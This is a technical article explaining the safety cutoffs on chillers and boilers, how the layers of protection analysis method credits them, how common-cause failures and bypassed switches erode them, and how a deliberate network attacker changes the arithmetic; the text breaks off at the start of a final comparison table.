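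Daikin Applied's controller has two limits at this stage. Above the "hold" limit it starts no more compressors on the circuit, and above the "unload" limit it reduces the load. A user can set either limit between 470 and 610 psi, and the software cutoff between 480 and 620 psi. These ranges overlap, so unless the software checks the order of the settings, a user could put the cutoff below the unload limit. The chiller would then stop without first reducing its load.

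The York machine's software cutoff relies on a sensor whose voltage rises with the pressure. The program treats a voltage below 0.3 or above 4.7 volts as a sensor failure and stops the circuit, so this check detects a broken wire. But a sensor that has drifted and shows 280 psi when the pressure is 330 psi passes the check. On an older chiller, described in York International's *York YCAS0130 User Manual*, the user enters the software cutoff, though the program rejects values far above the recommended one.

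The high-pressure switch avoids both problems because it has its own sensing element. In a typical design, refrigerant pushes a bellows or diaphragm against a spring, and the movement snaps a pair of contacts open at the set pressure. Springs vary slightly, so the switch has a tolerance of 8 psi. On a particular machine it may open anywhere from 329 to 345 psi, which is 4 to 20 psi above the software cutoff. The gap has to be wide enough for the software to act first, because the software can shut the compressor down gently. Johnson Controls (2022) gives the same pressures for another of its chillers.

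In the Trane circuit described earlier, the switch cuts the current to a contactor coil. On the York machine, the switch interrupts the run signal to the drive, so the compressor stops only if the drive responds to losing that signal. If firmware in the drive reads the signal, stopping the motor still depends on a program, even though the switch is mechanical.

Pressing the compressor contactor in by hand also bypasses the high-pressure control, because it forces the contacts together whether or not the contactor's coil has current, much as a weld would. Trane (2025) warns technicians never to do this while they pump refrigerant into the condenser coil, and classes it as an explosion hazard.

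In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening in the vessel. When the refrigerant pushes harder than the spring, the disc lifts and gas escapes, usually through a pipe to the open air. The valve needs no sensor, wiring or power. It does not stop the compressor, so it must be large enough to release gas as fast as the compressor can deliver it. After a release, the circuit cannot cool, the owner has to buy more refrigerant, and the valve may no longer close tightly. R-134a is also a greenhouse gas, more than a thousand times as potent as carbon dioxide by weight.

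The relief valve is the only device in the table that helps when something other than the compressor raises the pressure. For example, a fire next to a stopped chiller can heat the refrigerant until the vessel is close to bursting, and no switch can help because the machine is already off.

### Low pressure and ice

Low suction pressure can harm the compressor directly, because many compressor motors overheat when too little cold gas returns to cool them. In Ryan's report, Jörg Saar says that very low pressure can destroy a scroll compressor, a common type that squeezes gas between two spirals. A low-pressure switch stops the compressor before the pressure falls that far.

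The other danger is ice in the evaporator. The lower the pressure, the lower the temperature at which a refrigerant boils. Johnson Controls gives 24 psi (1.65 bar) as the typical low-pressure cutoff when the York machine chills plain water, and at that pressure R-134a boils at about −3°C. Flowing water can stay liquid against a tube that cold for a while, but standing water soon freezes. The water expands as it freezes and splits the tube. Water then enters the refrigerant circuit, where it can also ruin the compressor.

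Like the Johnson Controls board described earlier, the York machine's program ignores low suction pressure for the first 30 seconds after a start. It then raises the limit steadily from 10% to 100% of its full value over three minutes. Two minutes after the start, the limit is halfway up this ramp, at 55% of its full value of 24 psi, or about 13 psi.

Johnson Controls describes this cutoff as a backup for the flow switch, which every installation of the chiller must have. When the water stops moving, the flow switch detects it before the pressure falls. Another cutoff monitors the temperature of the water leaving the evaporator, which the company says could become too cold because of low flow or badly programmed setpoints. The temperature cutoff can therefore protect against a mistake in the settings, unless the person who made it also mistyped the cutoff temperature.

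A brief dip in pressure does less harm than a long one, so some programs tolerate short dips. On an older chiller from Daikin McQuay, a timer starts when the evaporator pressure falls below a set value. If the pressure recovers in time, the timer resets. Otherwise, the controller stops the circuit quickly. Johnson Controls has a similar function called "smart freeze", which stops the circuit if the pressure stays for too long below a level 1.7 psi above the ordinary cutoff.

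How cold the water may safely get depends on whether it contains antifreeze. On Daikin Applied's controller, a technician records this by setting "Evaporator Glycol" to yes or no. The controller accepts a freeze limit no lower than 2.2°C if the setting is no, but almost as low as −29°C if it is yes. If a technician wrongly chose yes for a machine filled with plain water, the controller would accept limits far below the water's freezing point, which would leave little protection against ice.

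On a coil that cools air, the freeze thermostat does the equivalent job, whether or not any refrigeration is running.

Stopping a chiller does not protect it from freezing weather either. The York machine has an electric evaporator heater that comes on below 4.4°C when no compressor is running, and the controller can also run the pump to keep water moving. Both need electricity, and Johnson Controls warns that an unexpected power cut in freezing temperatures can damage the evaporator very quickly. For a winter shutdown, it recommends draining the evaporator or replacing the water with an antifreeze mixture, neither of which depends on power or software.

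### The motor's own protection

An overloaded motor draws too much current and burns the insulation on its windings. Many small compressors have an overload protector inside the sealed shell, next to the windings. Its main part is often a disc made of two metals that expand at different rates, and the motor's current flows through the disc. Excess current and hot windings both heat the disc, and at a certain temperature it snaps into a different shape and breaks the circuit.

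This protector interrupts the motor current directly, so it can stop the compressor even when the contactor has welded shut. It also responds to faults that no other device in the machine measures, such as a stiff bearing. Broughton notes in Ryan's report that it has no reset button. It closes again when the motor has cooled.

Larger machines tend to measure motor temperature electronically. The York chiller's program reads three sensors in each motor, stops the compressor if any rises above 121°C, and prevents a restart above 116°C. If a sensor fails, a technician can set the program to ignore it, so the chiller can keep running with fewer measurements. The drive has a separate limit on motor current, which the factory sets with small adjusters on the drive's circuit board. The display shows this setting, but the keypad can't change it.

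### From the operating thermostat to the relief valve

The boiler in the earlier example should hold its water at 75°C and has a separate limit of 90°C. Suppose its pump stops while the burner is on, so the heat stays in the boiler. Normally the operating thermostat closes the gas valve at 75°C.

If the thermostat's contacts stick, or the controller has the wrong setpoint, the water keeps heating until the high-temperature limit opens at 90°C. A mechanical limit has its own bulb of liquid in the boiler water. The liquid expands as it warms and pushes the limit's contacts apart. This cuts the current to the gas valve, and a spring closes the valve. The water never boils, but the owner has no heating until someone finds the cause.

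Neither thermostat can stop the burner if the gas valve sticks open. The water then gets hotter and expands until the pressure opens the relief valve, commonly set at 3 bar on a small domestic boiler. Designers size this valve to carry away the burner's full output, because the burner may still be at full power when the valve opens.

Boilers need a valve of that size because of the energy stored in hot water under pressure. At 121°C, the American limit for low-pressure hot-water boilers, water stays liquid only because of the pressure. If the vessel split, about 4% of the water would boil almost at once. For 100 kilograms of water, that is about 4 kilograms of steam, which would fill about 6.5 cubic metres.

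When the relief valve lets out water and nothing replaces it, the level falls and parts of the boiler heat up with no water to cool them. The high-temperature limit may fail to detect this because its bulb responds slowly once steam or air surrounds it. A low-water cutoff measures the level instead. One type has a float that opens a switch as it sinks. Another passes a small current from a metal probe through the water to the boiler's wall. When the water drops below the probe, the current stops and a relay shuts off the fuel.

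A broken wire to the probe also stops the current, so the boiler shuts down safely. Scale or dirt that forms a conducting path between the probe and the wall is more dangerous, because the cutoff then signals that water is present when it is not. Sediment can cause a similar fault by holding up a float.

A low-water cutoff prevents cracked castings and warped tubes, and it also protects whoever comes to fix the boiler. Adding cold water to a red-hot, empty boiler can shatter the boiler or produce steam faster than any valve can release it, so the safe response is to shut off the fuel and let the metal cool.

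A furnace heats air instead of water, so it needs no water-level or pressure protection. Its high-temperature limit sits near the heat exchanger and opens if a clogged filter or a stopped fan traps the heat. If the furnace overheats anyway, or its gas valve fails to close, Trane (2023) instructs users to shut the gas supply valve before switching off the electricity. The order presumably matters because cutting the power first would stop the fan while the gas kept burning.

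### How a burner proves its flame

If a burner's flame goes out while the gas valve is open, gas collects in the boiler, and a hot surface or the next ignition spark can ignite it. The temperature limit won't close the valve, because the water is cooling. The burner therefore needs a continuous signal that the flame is lit, and the valve must close when that signal stops.

Older gas appliances use a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces a small voltage when hot. Its tip sits in the pilot flame, and the voltage powers an electromagnet that holds the gas valve open against a spring. When the flame goes out, the tip cools, the magnet weakens and the spring closes the valve. The device needs no outside power, but cooling can take up to a minute.

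Most newer gas boilers use a flame rod, which works because a flame conducts electricity. The control applies an alternating voltage between a metal rod in the flame and the burner. The burner's surface is much larger than the rod's, so current passes more easily in one direction than in the other. This produces a tiny direct current, typically a few millionths of an amp, and the control keeps the gas valve open only while it detects this current.

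The direct current is hard to produce by accident. If damp or a cracked insulator lets current leak between the rod and the burner, the current flows equally in both directions, so the control does not register it as a flame. A broken wire carries no current. Both faults close the valve. A layer of soot or silica on the rod also closes it, and is a common reason for a working boiler to shut down.

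Large burners often use infrared or ultraviolet scanners to detect the flame. Some ultraviolet tubes can fail and signal a flame when there is none. Burners that run for long periods therefore have a shutter that periodically covers the tube, and the control shuts off the fuel if the signal continues with the shutter closed. Controls generally also check for a false signal before each start and keep the gas valve closed if they find one.

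The longer a boiler takes to detect that its flame has gone out, the more unburnt gas collects. A boiler burning 24 kilowatts of natural gas uses about two-thirds of a litre per second. If the valve closes four seconds after the flame is lost, less than 3 litres escape. With a thermocouple that takes a minute, 40 litres escape. Natural gas can explode when it makes up about 5% of the air, so 40 litres could make 800 litres of air explosive, while 3 litres could do so to only about 60. This is why larger burners have electronic detection, even though a thermocouple is simpler and has no program that could fail.

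Many gas controls have two spring-closed valves in series, so that the second can still stop the gas if dirt keeps the first from closing.

### Reset and lockout

After a cutoff trips, it must be reset before the machine can run again. With automatic reset, the contacts close by themselves when the pressure or temperature returns to a safe value. Thermo King's *High Pressure Cutout Switch* describes this on a transport refrigeration unit. The switch stops the compressor, but the fans keep running, which helps cool the condenser. The controller keeps calling for cooling, so the compressor restarts as soon as the switch closes.

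The controller on that unit has no direct connection to the switch. If the unit's current drops by 7 amps for more than three seconds, the controller infers that the switch or the motor's overload protector has opened. After a minute it displays a message suggesting what to check, such as the condenser fan if the condenser is hot. If the switch stays open for five minutes, it raises an alarm. A switch that keeps opening and closing at shorter intervals would not trigger this alarm.

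Manual reset keeps the machine off until a person acts. In Ryan's report, Saar says this can be annoying but ensures that someone looks at the problem before the machine restarts. Automatic reset suits temporary causes, such as an unusually hot afternoon, but is a very poor choice for a dry boiler because the cause gets worse with each attempt to restart.

Lockout after repeated trips is a compromise between the two. Under Trane's rule of four consecutive openings, a machine with a lasting fault restarts only three times after the first trip, which limits the damage. For low-pressure trips, the three-minute wait before each restart puts the fourth trip at least nine minutes after the first, which gives a passing disturbance time to clear.

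Trane counts openings within one call for cooling, so the count presumably restarts if the call ends between openings. If a faulty thermostat or building management system kept cancelling and renewing the call, the count might never reach four, and the compressor would keep hitting its limit.

Johnson Controls instead counts faults within a set period. After most faults, the York chiller restarts automatically following a 120-second delay, but a third fault on the same circuit within 90 minutes locks that circuit out. Interrupted calls do not affect this count, but faults spaced far enough apart avoid the lockout. A circuit that trips every 40 minutes locks out on its third trip, 80 minutes after the first. One that trips every 50 minutes could stop and restart more than 28 times a day without locking out, because it never trips three times within 90 minutes.

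Some of the York machine's trips never lead to a lockout. One is for outdoor air above 54°C, which is reasonable, since nobody on site can change the outdoor temperature. Another is for water leaving the evaporator too cold, which seems harder to justify because a wrong setpoint could repeatedly bring the water close to freezing. The low-pressure cutoff, which does count towards a lockout, may catch the worst of these cases.

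"Manual" resets also differ in how much effort they take. On some pressure switches, the operator presses a button on the switch itself. On the York chiller, the operator turns a "system switch" off and on at the keypad, but this switch is a software setting. Daikin Applied says its controller accepts a command to clear alarms sent over a building network. Where that command can release a lockout, a reset doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked at the machine.

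### What the codes keep separate

The main American code on boiler cutoffs is CSD-1, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). It covers automatically fired boilers with a fuel input below 12.5 million British thermal units per hour, or about 3.7 megawatts. A hot-water boiler needs an operating control and a separate high-temperature limit, each with its own sensing element and switch. The limit must have manual reset. Steam boilers need the same arrangement for pressure, plus two low-water cutoffs. The cutoff that acts at the lower water level must have manual reset.

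The rule about sensing elements prevents a single drifting sensor from affecting both the control and the limit. CSD-1 is less strict about the fuel valves, and allows the control and the limit to act on the same ones.

The York chiller's manual lists two refrigeration codes, ASHRAE 15 in the United States and EN 378 in Europe. It cites the 2008 edition of EN 378, which a revision replaced in 2016. ASHRAE 15 requires a pressure-limiting device on most systems whose compressors could exceed the design pressure, and it allows no stop valve between the compressor and this device. If a technician closed such a valve, the device could not detect a rise in pressure on the compressor's side.

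ASHRAE 15 also requires that, where a relief valve protects the high-pressure side, the switch be set no higher than 90% of the valve's setting. A switch with a nominal setting of 337 psi therefore needs a relief valve set at about 375 psi or more. EN 378 has a similar margin. The margin allows the compressor to stop before any refrigerant is lost, even if the switch opens a little late.

EN 378 distinguishes pressure switches by how they reset. A pressure limiter resets automatically, a pressure cut-out must be reset by hand, and a safety pressure cut-out must be reset by hand with a tool. Because it needs a tool, the safety cut-out cannot be reset remotely and is unlikely to be reset carelessly. Larger systems may need more than one kind of switch.

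The codes do not require all of these devices to be free of software. ASHRAE 15 defines a pressure-limiting device to include electronic as well as mechanical ones. Compliance with the code therefore does not guarantee that a switch works without software, so an owner who wants one that does has to check the wiring diagram.

### Leak detection for mildly flammable refrigerants

Manufacturers are replacing older refrigerants with ones that warm the climate less, and many of the replacements can burn. R-32 is in class A2L, which means it has low toxicity and its flame spreads slowly. Pressure switches give little protection against this hazard, because a small leak into a closed room may take a long time to lower the suction pressure, and the gas in the room can become flammable before the low-pressure cutoff trips.

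For indoor systems that hold enough refrigerant to create this danger, the codes also require a refrigerant detector. It must respond at or below a quarter of the lowest concentration at which the refrigerant can burn. For R-32, that lowest concentration is about 14% by volume, so the detector has to respond by about 3.5%. The system then stops the compressor, runs a fan to dilute the gas, and in some installations switches off nearby heaters that could ignite it.

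Stopping the compressor needs no power, but running the fan does, and a broken wire to the fan would go unnoticed unless the fan also runs in daily use. Designers therefore often use the ordinary supply fan, because people soon notice when it stops. The detector is normally an electronic device with firmware, so the new protection also adds a program to the safety chain.

Daikin Applied relies instead on the location of its R-32 chiller, which it allows only outdoors, away from the general public, with no roof above it and no permanent walls close by. Because R-32 may have no smell, technicians must check the area before and during their work with a refrigerant detector that does not produce sparks.

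## Independent protection layers and how their reliability is calculated

The high-pressure switch and the relief valve can each prevent a chiller from bursting. How much they reduce the risk depends on how often each one fails and whether a single fault can disable both. Chemical companies developed a simple method for estimating this reduction in the 1990s, and it works for chillers as well as refineries.

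### What counts as a layer

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent protection layer (IPL)* defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its harmful end and is unaffected by the initiating event or any other layer. The initiating event is the failure that starts the scenario, such as a controller keeping a compressor running with its fans off. A measure that might help but doesn't meet this definition is only a safeguard.

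In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The British version of the criteria came after this accident, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), which requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and does it in time. A high-pressure alarm is a layer only together with a person who hears it, knows which machine to stop and can get there soon enough. A relief valve that is too small for the compressor is not effective, even if it opens perfectly.

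An independent layer shares no part with the initiating event or with another layer. On a strict reading, two layers that share even one sensor or valve count as one layer. The rule also applies to people, so an operator who has made a mistake can't count as the protection against it.

In *LOPA in Action*, Bridges and Casarez (2020) say that a protection layer must work at least nine times out of ten. They count every pipe, isolating valve and bypass that could keep the layer from working as part of it.

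Auditable means that the owner can test the layer and show the results. One worksheet in Bridges and Casarez's paper covers a drum that would burst if hot liquid flowed back into it from a reactor. The line has two check valves, which let liquid through in only one direction, but nobody inspects or tests them. The worksheet therefore lists them as safeguards but gives them no credit. They might well work, but the plant has no evidence of how often. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, companies often ignore auditability until someone has to do the audit.

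AIChE's entry also includes access security (control over who can alter a layer) and management of change (a review of each alteration). Both matter more for programmable devices than for spring-operated ones. The boiler limit that accepts new settings over the building network would need good evidence of both.

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, points out that a device can be a protection layer in one scenario and not in another. A relief valve protects a chiller against bursting but not against loss of refrigerant, because the valve releases refrigerant when it opens.

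### Layers of protection analysis and safety integrity levels

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with one initiating event and one harmful outcome. The analyst estimates how often the event happens and multiplies that by each independent layer's probability of failing to respond. The result is the expected frequency of the outcome, which the analyst compares with a target set by the owner. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), reports that the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won earlier arguments about how many layers were enough.

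A layer's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when needed. A pressure switch with a probability of 0.01 fails to stop the compressor an average of once in every hundred times the pressure gets too high.

When the existing layers do not meet the target, a plant can add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and final elements used only to bring the plant to a safe state. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants, grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL).

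| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Rockwell Automation's *SIL 2 Safety Function* describes a safety function that does much the same job as a chiller's high-pressure switch. A transmitter sends the pressure reading to a safety controller, which compares it with a limit. While the pressure is normal, two output channels together keep a relay energised, and the relay powers a valve. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the controller turns both channels off. Losing either channel releases the relay, and the valve moves to its safe position. A fault in the transmitter or its input module has the same effect as high pressure. Although the function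 depends on a program, its rating is based on duplicated outputs, self-checks and scheduled tests.

Analysts give an ordinary controller much less credit. According to HSE's *Functional safety*, engineers normally design basic control systems for flexible operation and maximum production, not to prevent accidents. IEC 61511 therefore lets an analyst claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.1 a year, for a control system that does not conform to the standard. For a protection that runs on such a system, the analyst may claim a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1.

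### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A chiller's controller fails about once in ten years in a way that leaves the compressor running and the fans off. Without protection, the condenser would then burst. The high-pressure switch and the relief valve each fail on demand with probability 0.01.

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 bursts a year

That is one burst in 100,000 years for a single chiller, or one every ten years among 10,000 such chillers. The relief valve has to open whenever the controller and the switch have both failed. That happens far more often, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, and each time the owner loses the refrigerant.

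An analyst then notices that the controller also has a software cutoff for high pressure, and assigns it a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, the lowest allowed for a control system.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 bursts a year

The chiller now appears ten times safer, although it has not changed. If the owner's target were 0.000001 a year, a design that missed the target would appear to meet it.

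The mistake is in the second 0.1. Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier failures have already happened. The software cutoff may well fail only one time in ten when the controller is healthy. In this scenario the controller has already failed, and the cutoff is a few lines of the same program, with the same sensor and the same output. Its probability of failure is close to 1, so the result goes back to 0.00001. (All these figures describe failures that happen by chance. They do not say how often someone would cause one deliberately.)

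Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, shows how to credit a petrol tank's high-level alarm correctly. When the initiating event is a human error, such as sending fuel to the wrong tank, Chambers gives the alarm a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. When the initiating event is a failure of the tank's gauge, the probability is 1, because the alarm relies on that gauge.

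Practising analysts sometimes treat layers as independent when they are not. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to HSE. In many of them the layers were not clearly independent, and often the same level sensor or PLC appeared in more than one layer. One company counted failure of the tank gauge as an initiating event and then credited the same gauge's alarms at 0.3.

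The Process Safety Leadership Group has a more lenient rule. It lets an analyst credit a control system once even when part of it caused the problem, provided the failed function and the protective one are sufficiently independent. The two functions need separate sensors and final elements, and normally separate input and output cards, so that they share only the processor. A detailed analysis has to support the claim, and some companies' policies forbid it. The chiller's software cutoff would not qualify, because it shares everything with the control function. A spare processor on hot standby would not help much either. Ed Marszal insists on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis that hot standby is not redundancy, and a standby that runs the same program on the same readings will repeat the same mistake.

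The calculation also covers only one cause. Chambers lists five ways for the petrol tank to overflow. The worst of them alone requires a new protection with a probability of failure of about 0.017, which is SIL 1, but the five together require about 0.0046, which is SIL 2. A chiller's condenser can also overheat because a fan motor burns out or something blocks the airflow. If that also happens once in ten years, and the same switch and relief valve respond, the expected frequency of a burst doubles to 0.00002 a year.

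### What a test interval does to the figure

Because a failed pressure switch can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or needs it, its probability of failure on demand depends on how long a fault can stay hidden. Let λ be the number of dangerous failures a year and T the number of years between tests. Just after a successful test, the probability that the switch has failed is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line and reaches about λT just before the next test. The average over the whole interval is half of that:

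average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If the switch fails at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in fifty years, yearly tests give an average probability of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 that it has failed, the figure in the chiller example. Testing every five years gives 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 0.05, which raises the expected frequency of a burst from a controller failure to 0.00005 a year. This linear formula slightly overestimates the average (the exact value is 0.048), but the error hardly matters when the failure rate itself is a rough estimate. It matters more that the probability rises between tests, reaching nearly one in ten shortly before the five-year test.

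Multiplying two such averages slightly underestimates the chance that both devices have failed if a technician tests them on the same day, because both are then most likely to have failed just before the tests. The average chance is λ²T²/3, a third more than the λ²T²/4 that the multiplication gives. If the technician tests one device halfway between tests of the other, the average falls to about λ²T²/5.

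The formula suits protections that are rarely needed. Rockwell Automation assumes at most one demand a year for its function, and uses a test interval of one year for the transmitter and valve but ten years for the safety controller and its modules. The function fails if any essential part does, so its probability of failure is roughly the sum of the parts' probabilities. The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that sensors and final elements typically contribute most to a control system's failures. That finding comes from operating experience with plant equipment, so it is little reassurance about programming mistakes that no demand has yet exposed.

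The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. Disconnecting a wire from the high-pressure switch to see if the compressor stops checks the wiring and the contactor, but the switch might still fail to respond to pressure. For a full test, the technician restricts airflow through the condenser, watches a gauge and stands ready to stop the compressor by hand. On the York chiller, the software cutoff would normally act first, so the technician would have to suspend it for the test and remember to restore it.

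Relief valves are harder to test in place because opening one releases refrigerant. Owners often replace them after some years instead, and an isolating valve makes that easier. But someone can leave the isolating valve closed. Bridges and Casarez put the probability of this at 0.01 to 0.04, from data at process sites, and conclude that a relief valve with an isolating valve in its path cannot be credited with a failure probability of 0.01. Adding the relief valve's own 0.01 gives a total of 0.02 to 0.05, which makes the chiller's result two to five times worse. Many large refrigeration vessels avoid the problem with two relief valves on a three-way valve, which closes off one only by opening the other.

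### Failures with a common cause

A designer who thinks a failure probability of 0.01 is too high might fit a second high-pressure switch, so that either one can stop the compressor. If the switches failed independently, the probability that both had failed would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But a single cause can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Switches from one production batch may have the same weak spring, dirt can block the fitting through which both sense the pressure, or a technician can set both too high on the same visit.

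The usual way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, the share of a device's failures that disable its twin as well. If p is the probability that one device fails on demand, then

probability that both fail ≈ p² + βp

With p = 0.01 and β = 10%, the result is 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent switches. The second switch makes the protection about nine times better, rather than the hundred times expected from simply multiplying the probabilities. A third identical switch would achieve almost nothing, because the 0.001 from common causes would remain. After the second switch, it makes more sense to reduce β, for instance by buying a different make and connecting it at a different point.

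The high-pressure switch and the relief valve already differ in this way. Only the switch is electrical, and the two have different makers and springs. Some causes could still make both fail. For example, a supplier who confused two refrigerants might fit both devices with settings for R-32 on a machine built for R-134a, whose pressures are about half as high. If only 1% of failures are common, the two fail together with probability 0.0002, and the chiller's burst rate doubles to 0.00002 a year. At 10%, the rate would be 0.00011 a year.

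Nobody can measure β well for a particular pair of devices, because common-cause failures are rare. Analysts generally choose a value from checklists about separation, diversity and maintenance. IEC 61511 requires an assessment of common causes but accepts a qualitative one. Estimating β is even harder for two programs, because their programmers may have made the same mistake. Bridges and Casarez warn that errors such as a bypass left open or a blocked sensing line can have a probability of 0.01 or more. A function with a calculated rating of SIL 2 or SIL 3 may then perform no better than SIL 1.

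### Welded contacts

If a contactor's contacts weld together, neither the controller nor the high-pressure switch can stop the compressor, because both work by cutting the current to the contactor's coil. Jones (1991), in a patent on protecting compressors from this failure, attributes the welding to a surge of current while the contacts are opening. A solid-state relay has no moving contacts, but it can also fail to cut the current if a short circuit forms inside it.

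A weld can itself be the initiating event. Assume, again for illustration, that the contacts weld once in a hundred years, and that the fans stop when the controller ends the call for cooling while the compressor runs on. The pressure rises and the switch opens without effect, which leaves only the relief valve:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year

This frequency is ten times that from controller failures, even though the weld is ten times rarer. An analysis that started only from controller failures would miss the larger risk. The motor's overload protector might still stop the machine, but it responds to current and heat, so it may act too late to limit the pressure.

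The contactor also matters when the fan motor burns out. The controller is still healthy, so the software cutoff can work, but it stops the compressor through the same contactor as the switch. Suppose that a stuck contactor accounts for 0.001 of the switch's 0.01 probability of failure. The software cutoff can help with the other 0.009 and fails one time in ten, so the two together fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019. Treating them as independent would give 0.001. The strict rule counts them as one layer, with a failure probability of 0.01. Slides from HSE (2016) apply the strict rule when an operator's response shares a sensor or final element with another layer, and state that HSE would not accept the credit. For a chiller, the strict rule undervalues the software cutoff, but the owner does not have to defend an estimate of how often contactors stick.

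Jones discusses several remedies. A valve in the compressor's housing can let gas bypass the normal path, which prevents an explosion but usually doesn't save the compressor. A circuit breaker that opens all the power lines at high pressure, temperature or current works, but Jones calls it very expensive. The patent's own method uses a program that detects from temperatures that the compressor is still running after the command to stop. The program then switches the heat pump back and forth between heating and cooling, which keeps a load on the compressor until someone arrives. This method needs a working controller, and a patent is not evidence of performance in the field.

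Adding a second contactor in series addresses the problem more directly. Two identical contactors that open at the same instant might both weld in the same surge, a common-cause failure of the kind the beta factor accounts for. Designers can reduce this risk by having one open slightly before the other, so that the second normally opens with no current flowing. Process plants do something similar with valves. Mavtech Global's *Safety instrumented systems*, an engineer's list of practical tips, recommends never relying on a control valve alone to shut off a flow, and adding a separate block valve that the safety system closes at the same time.

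### Shared sensors and bridged switches

The tank at Buncefield had two forms of level control, according to the official account, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*. Employees monitored the filling with a gauge, and an independent high-level switch was meant to stop it automatically. The gauge stuck. An analysis by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, shows that the alarms failed too, because they took their readings from the gauge. The gauge had stuck so often before that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks.

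On the York chiller, unloading and the software cutoff share one electronic pressure sensor, so a sensor that reads too low disables both. Because they share this sensor, the program's functions together get at most one credit, however many there are, and none if the sensor's failure started the scenario. Mavtech Global notes that copying the reading to another computer doesn't help, because both computers still depend on the original instrument. Even the high-pressure switch would not be independent if it and the electronic sensor were connected through the same narrow pipe, which dirt could block.

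Buncefield's high-level switch had its own sensor, but it failed because a padlock was missing. DNV GL's *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (2016) explains that technicians had to refit the padlock after each test to hold the switch's test lever in place. According to IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, nobody on the site really understood what the padlock was for, and tanks had operated for months without working switches. The switch was designed to be independent, but the people who maintained it could disable it without knowing.

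On a chiller or a cold room, a technician is more likely to disable a switch knowingly. After a third false trip on a hot afternoon, with food warming on the shelves, the technician joins the switch's terminals with a wire and orders a new switch. Until it arrives, the probability of failure on demand is 1. If the switch spends 18 days of the year bridged, or about 5% of the time, its average becomes

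0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

and the expected frequency of a burst rises sixfold. A perfect switch would hardly improve matters, since the 5% would remain. A forgotten wire is worse. The chiller runs without interruption, so nobody has a reason to look, and with yearly tests the wire stays in place for six months on average.

Reducing false trips therefore makes a chiller safer as well as more convenient. Sometimes cleaning the condenser is enough to keep the pressure from approaching the limit. Where a false trip is very costly, a designer can fit three switches and stop the machine when any two open, though few building chillers justify the expense. A single faulty switch then can't stop the compressor or prevent a stop. Using two switches that must both open would also reduce false trips, but it would double the chance of a dangerous failure to about 0.02, because either switch could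 block the stop. With three switches, that chance is about 0.0003, excluding failures with a common cause, which would probably account for most of the risk.

Some bypasses are unavoidable during tests and repairs. Jay Griffin, writing for Mavtech Global, reports that some plants let operators bypass a safety function with a password or a key, while others allow only engineers to do so. Griffin prefers to restrict bypasses to engineers and advises redesigning any function that operators frequently need to bypass.

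## Protection against a deliberate attacker

The figure of 0.01 for a chiller's high-pressure switch comes from records of how often such switches fail by themselves. Nobody has comparable records for protections that a person is trying to disable. An attacker on the building network can within a few minutes switch off every protection that the network reaches, and can wait for a day when the others are out of order.

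### What failure rates leave out

*If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) lists the assumptions behind the usual reliability calculation: the equipment stays much the same over time, its parts fail independently and at random, and the people who work on it are honest. An attacker may break all of these assumptions at once. In one of the paper's examples, pumps follow harmful commands while the sensors give wrong readings. An ordinary safety analysis would leave this case out because two faults that match so well almost never happen together by chance.

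The beta factor, which accounts for failures with a common cause, doesn't solve the problem. If two controllers accept commands over the same network with the same password, an attacker who can disable one can nearly always disable the other, so beta would be close to 100%.

Failure rates for springs and relays change slowly, and engineers share what they learn from accidents. Makers of digital equipment, however, often keep a software flaw secret until they have a fix, because publishing it would help attackers. The discovery of a flaw can suddenly make a controller much easier to attack, even though nothing in the plant room has changed. StJohn-Green and Wetherill therefore want owners to reassess the risk whenever they learn of a new flaw, not only on fixed dates.

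The number of attacks per year is even harder to estimate. Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, consider it impossible to define a frequency for deliberate acts. de Salis (2021), in *CYBER and IEC61511*, says there is too little data for now, so any assessment has to be qualitative. An owner can still work out the probable consequences of an attack.

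### The chiller calculation for one attack

In the earlier calculation, the controller left the compressor running with the fans off about once in ten years. An attacker who has taken over the controller can do this at will, so the controller's failure becomes certain. The attacker cannot tamper with the mechanical switch or the relief valve, so each still has a 0.01 probability of failing.

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts per attack

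Suppose the owner replaces the switch with a safety controller on the same network, and the attacker reaches that too.

1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 bursts per attack

The second design is a hundred times worse, however effective the safety controller is. The controller may well be better than the switch against random failures. The table uses an assumed probability of 0.001 that the controller fails on demand, which is at the better end of SIL 2.

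| Protection against high pressure | Bursts a year from random controller failures | Bursts per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical switch and relief valve | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
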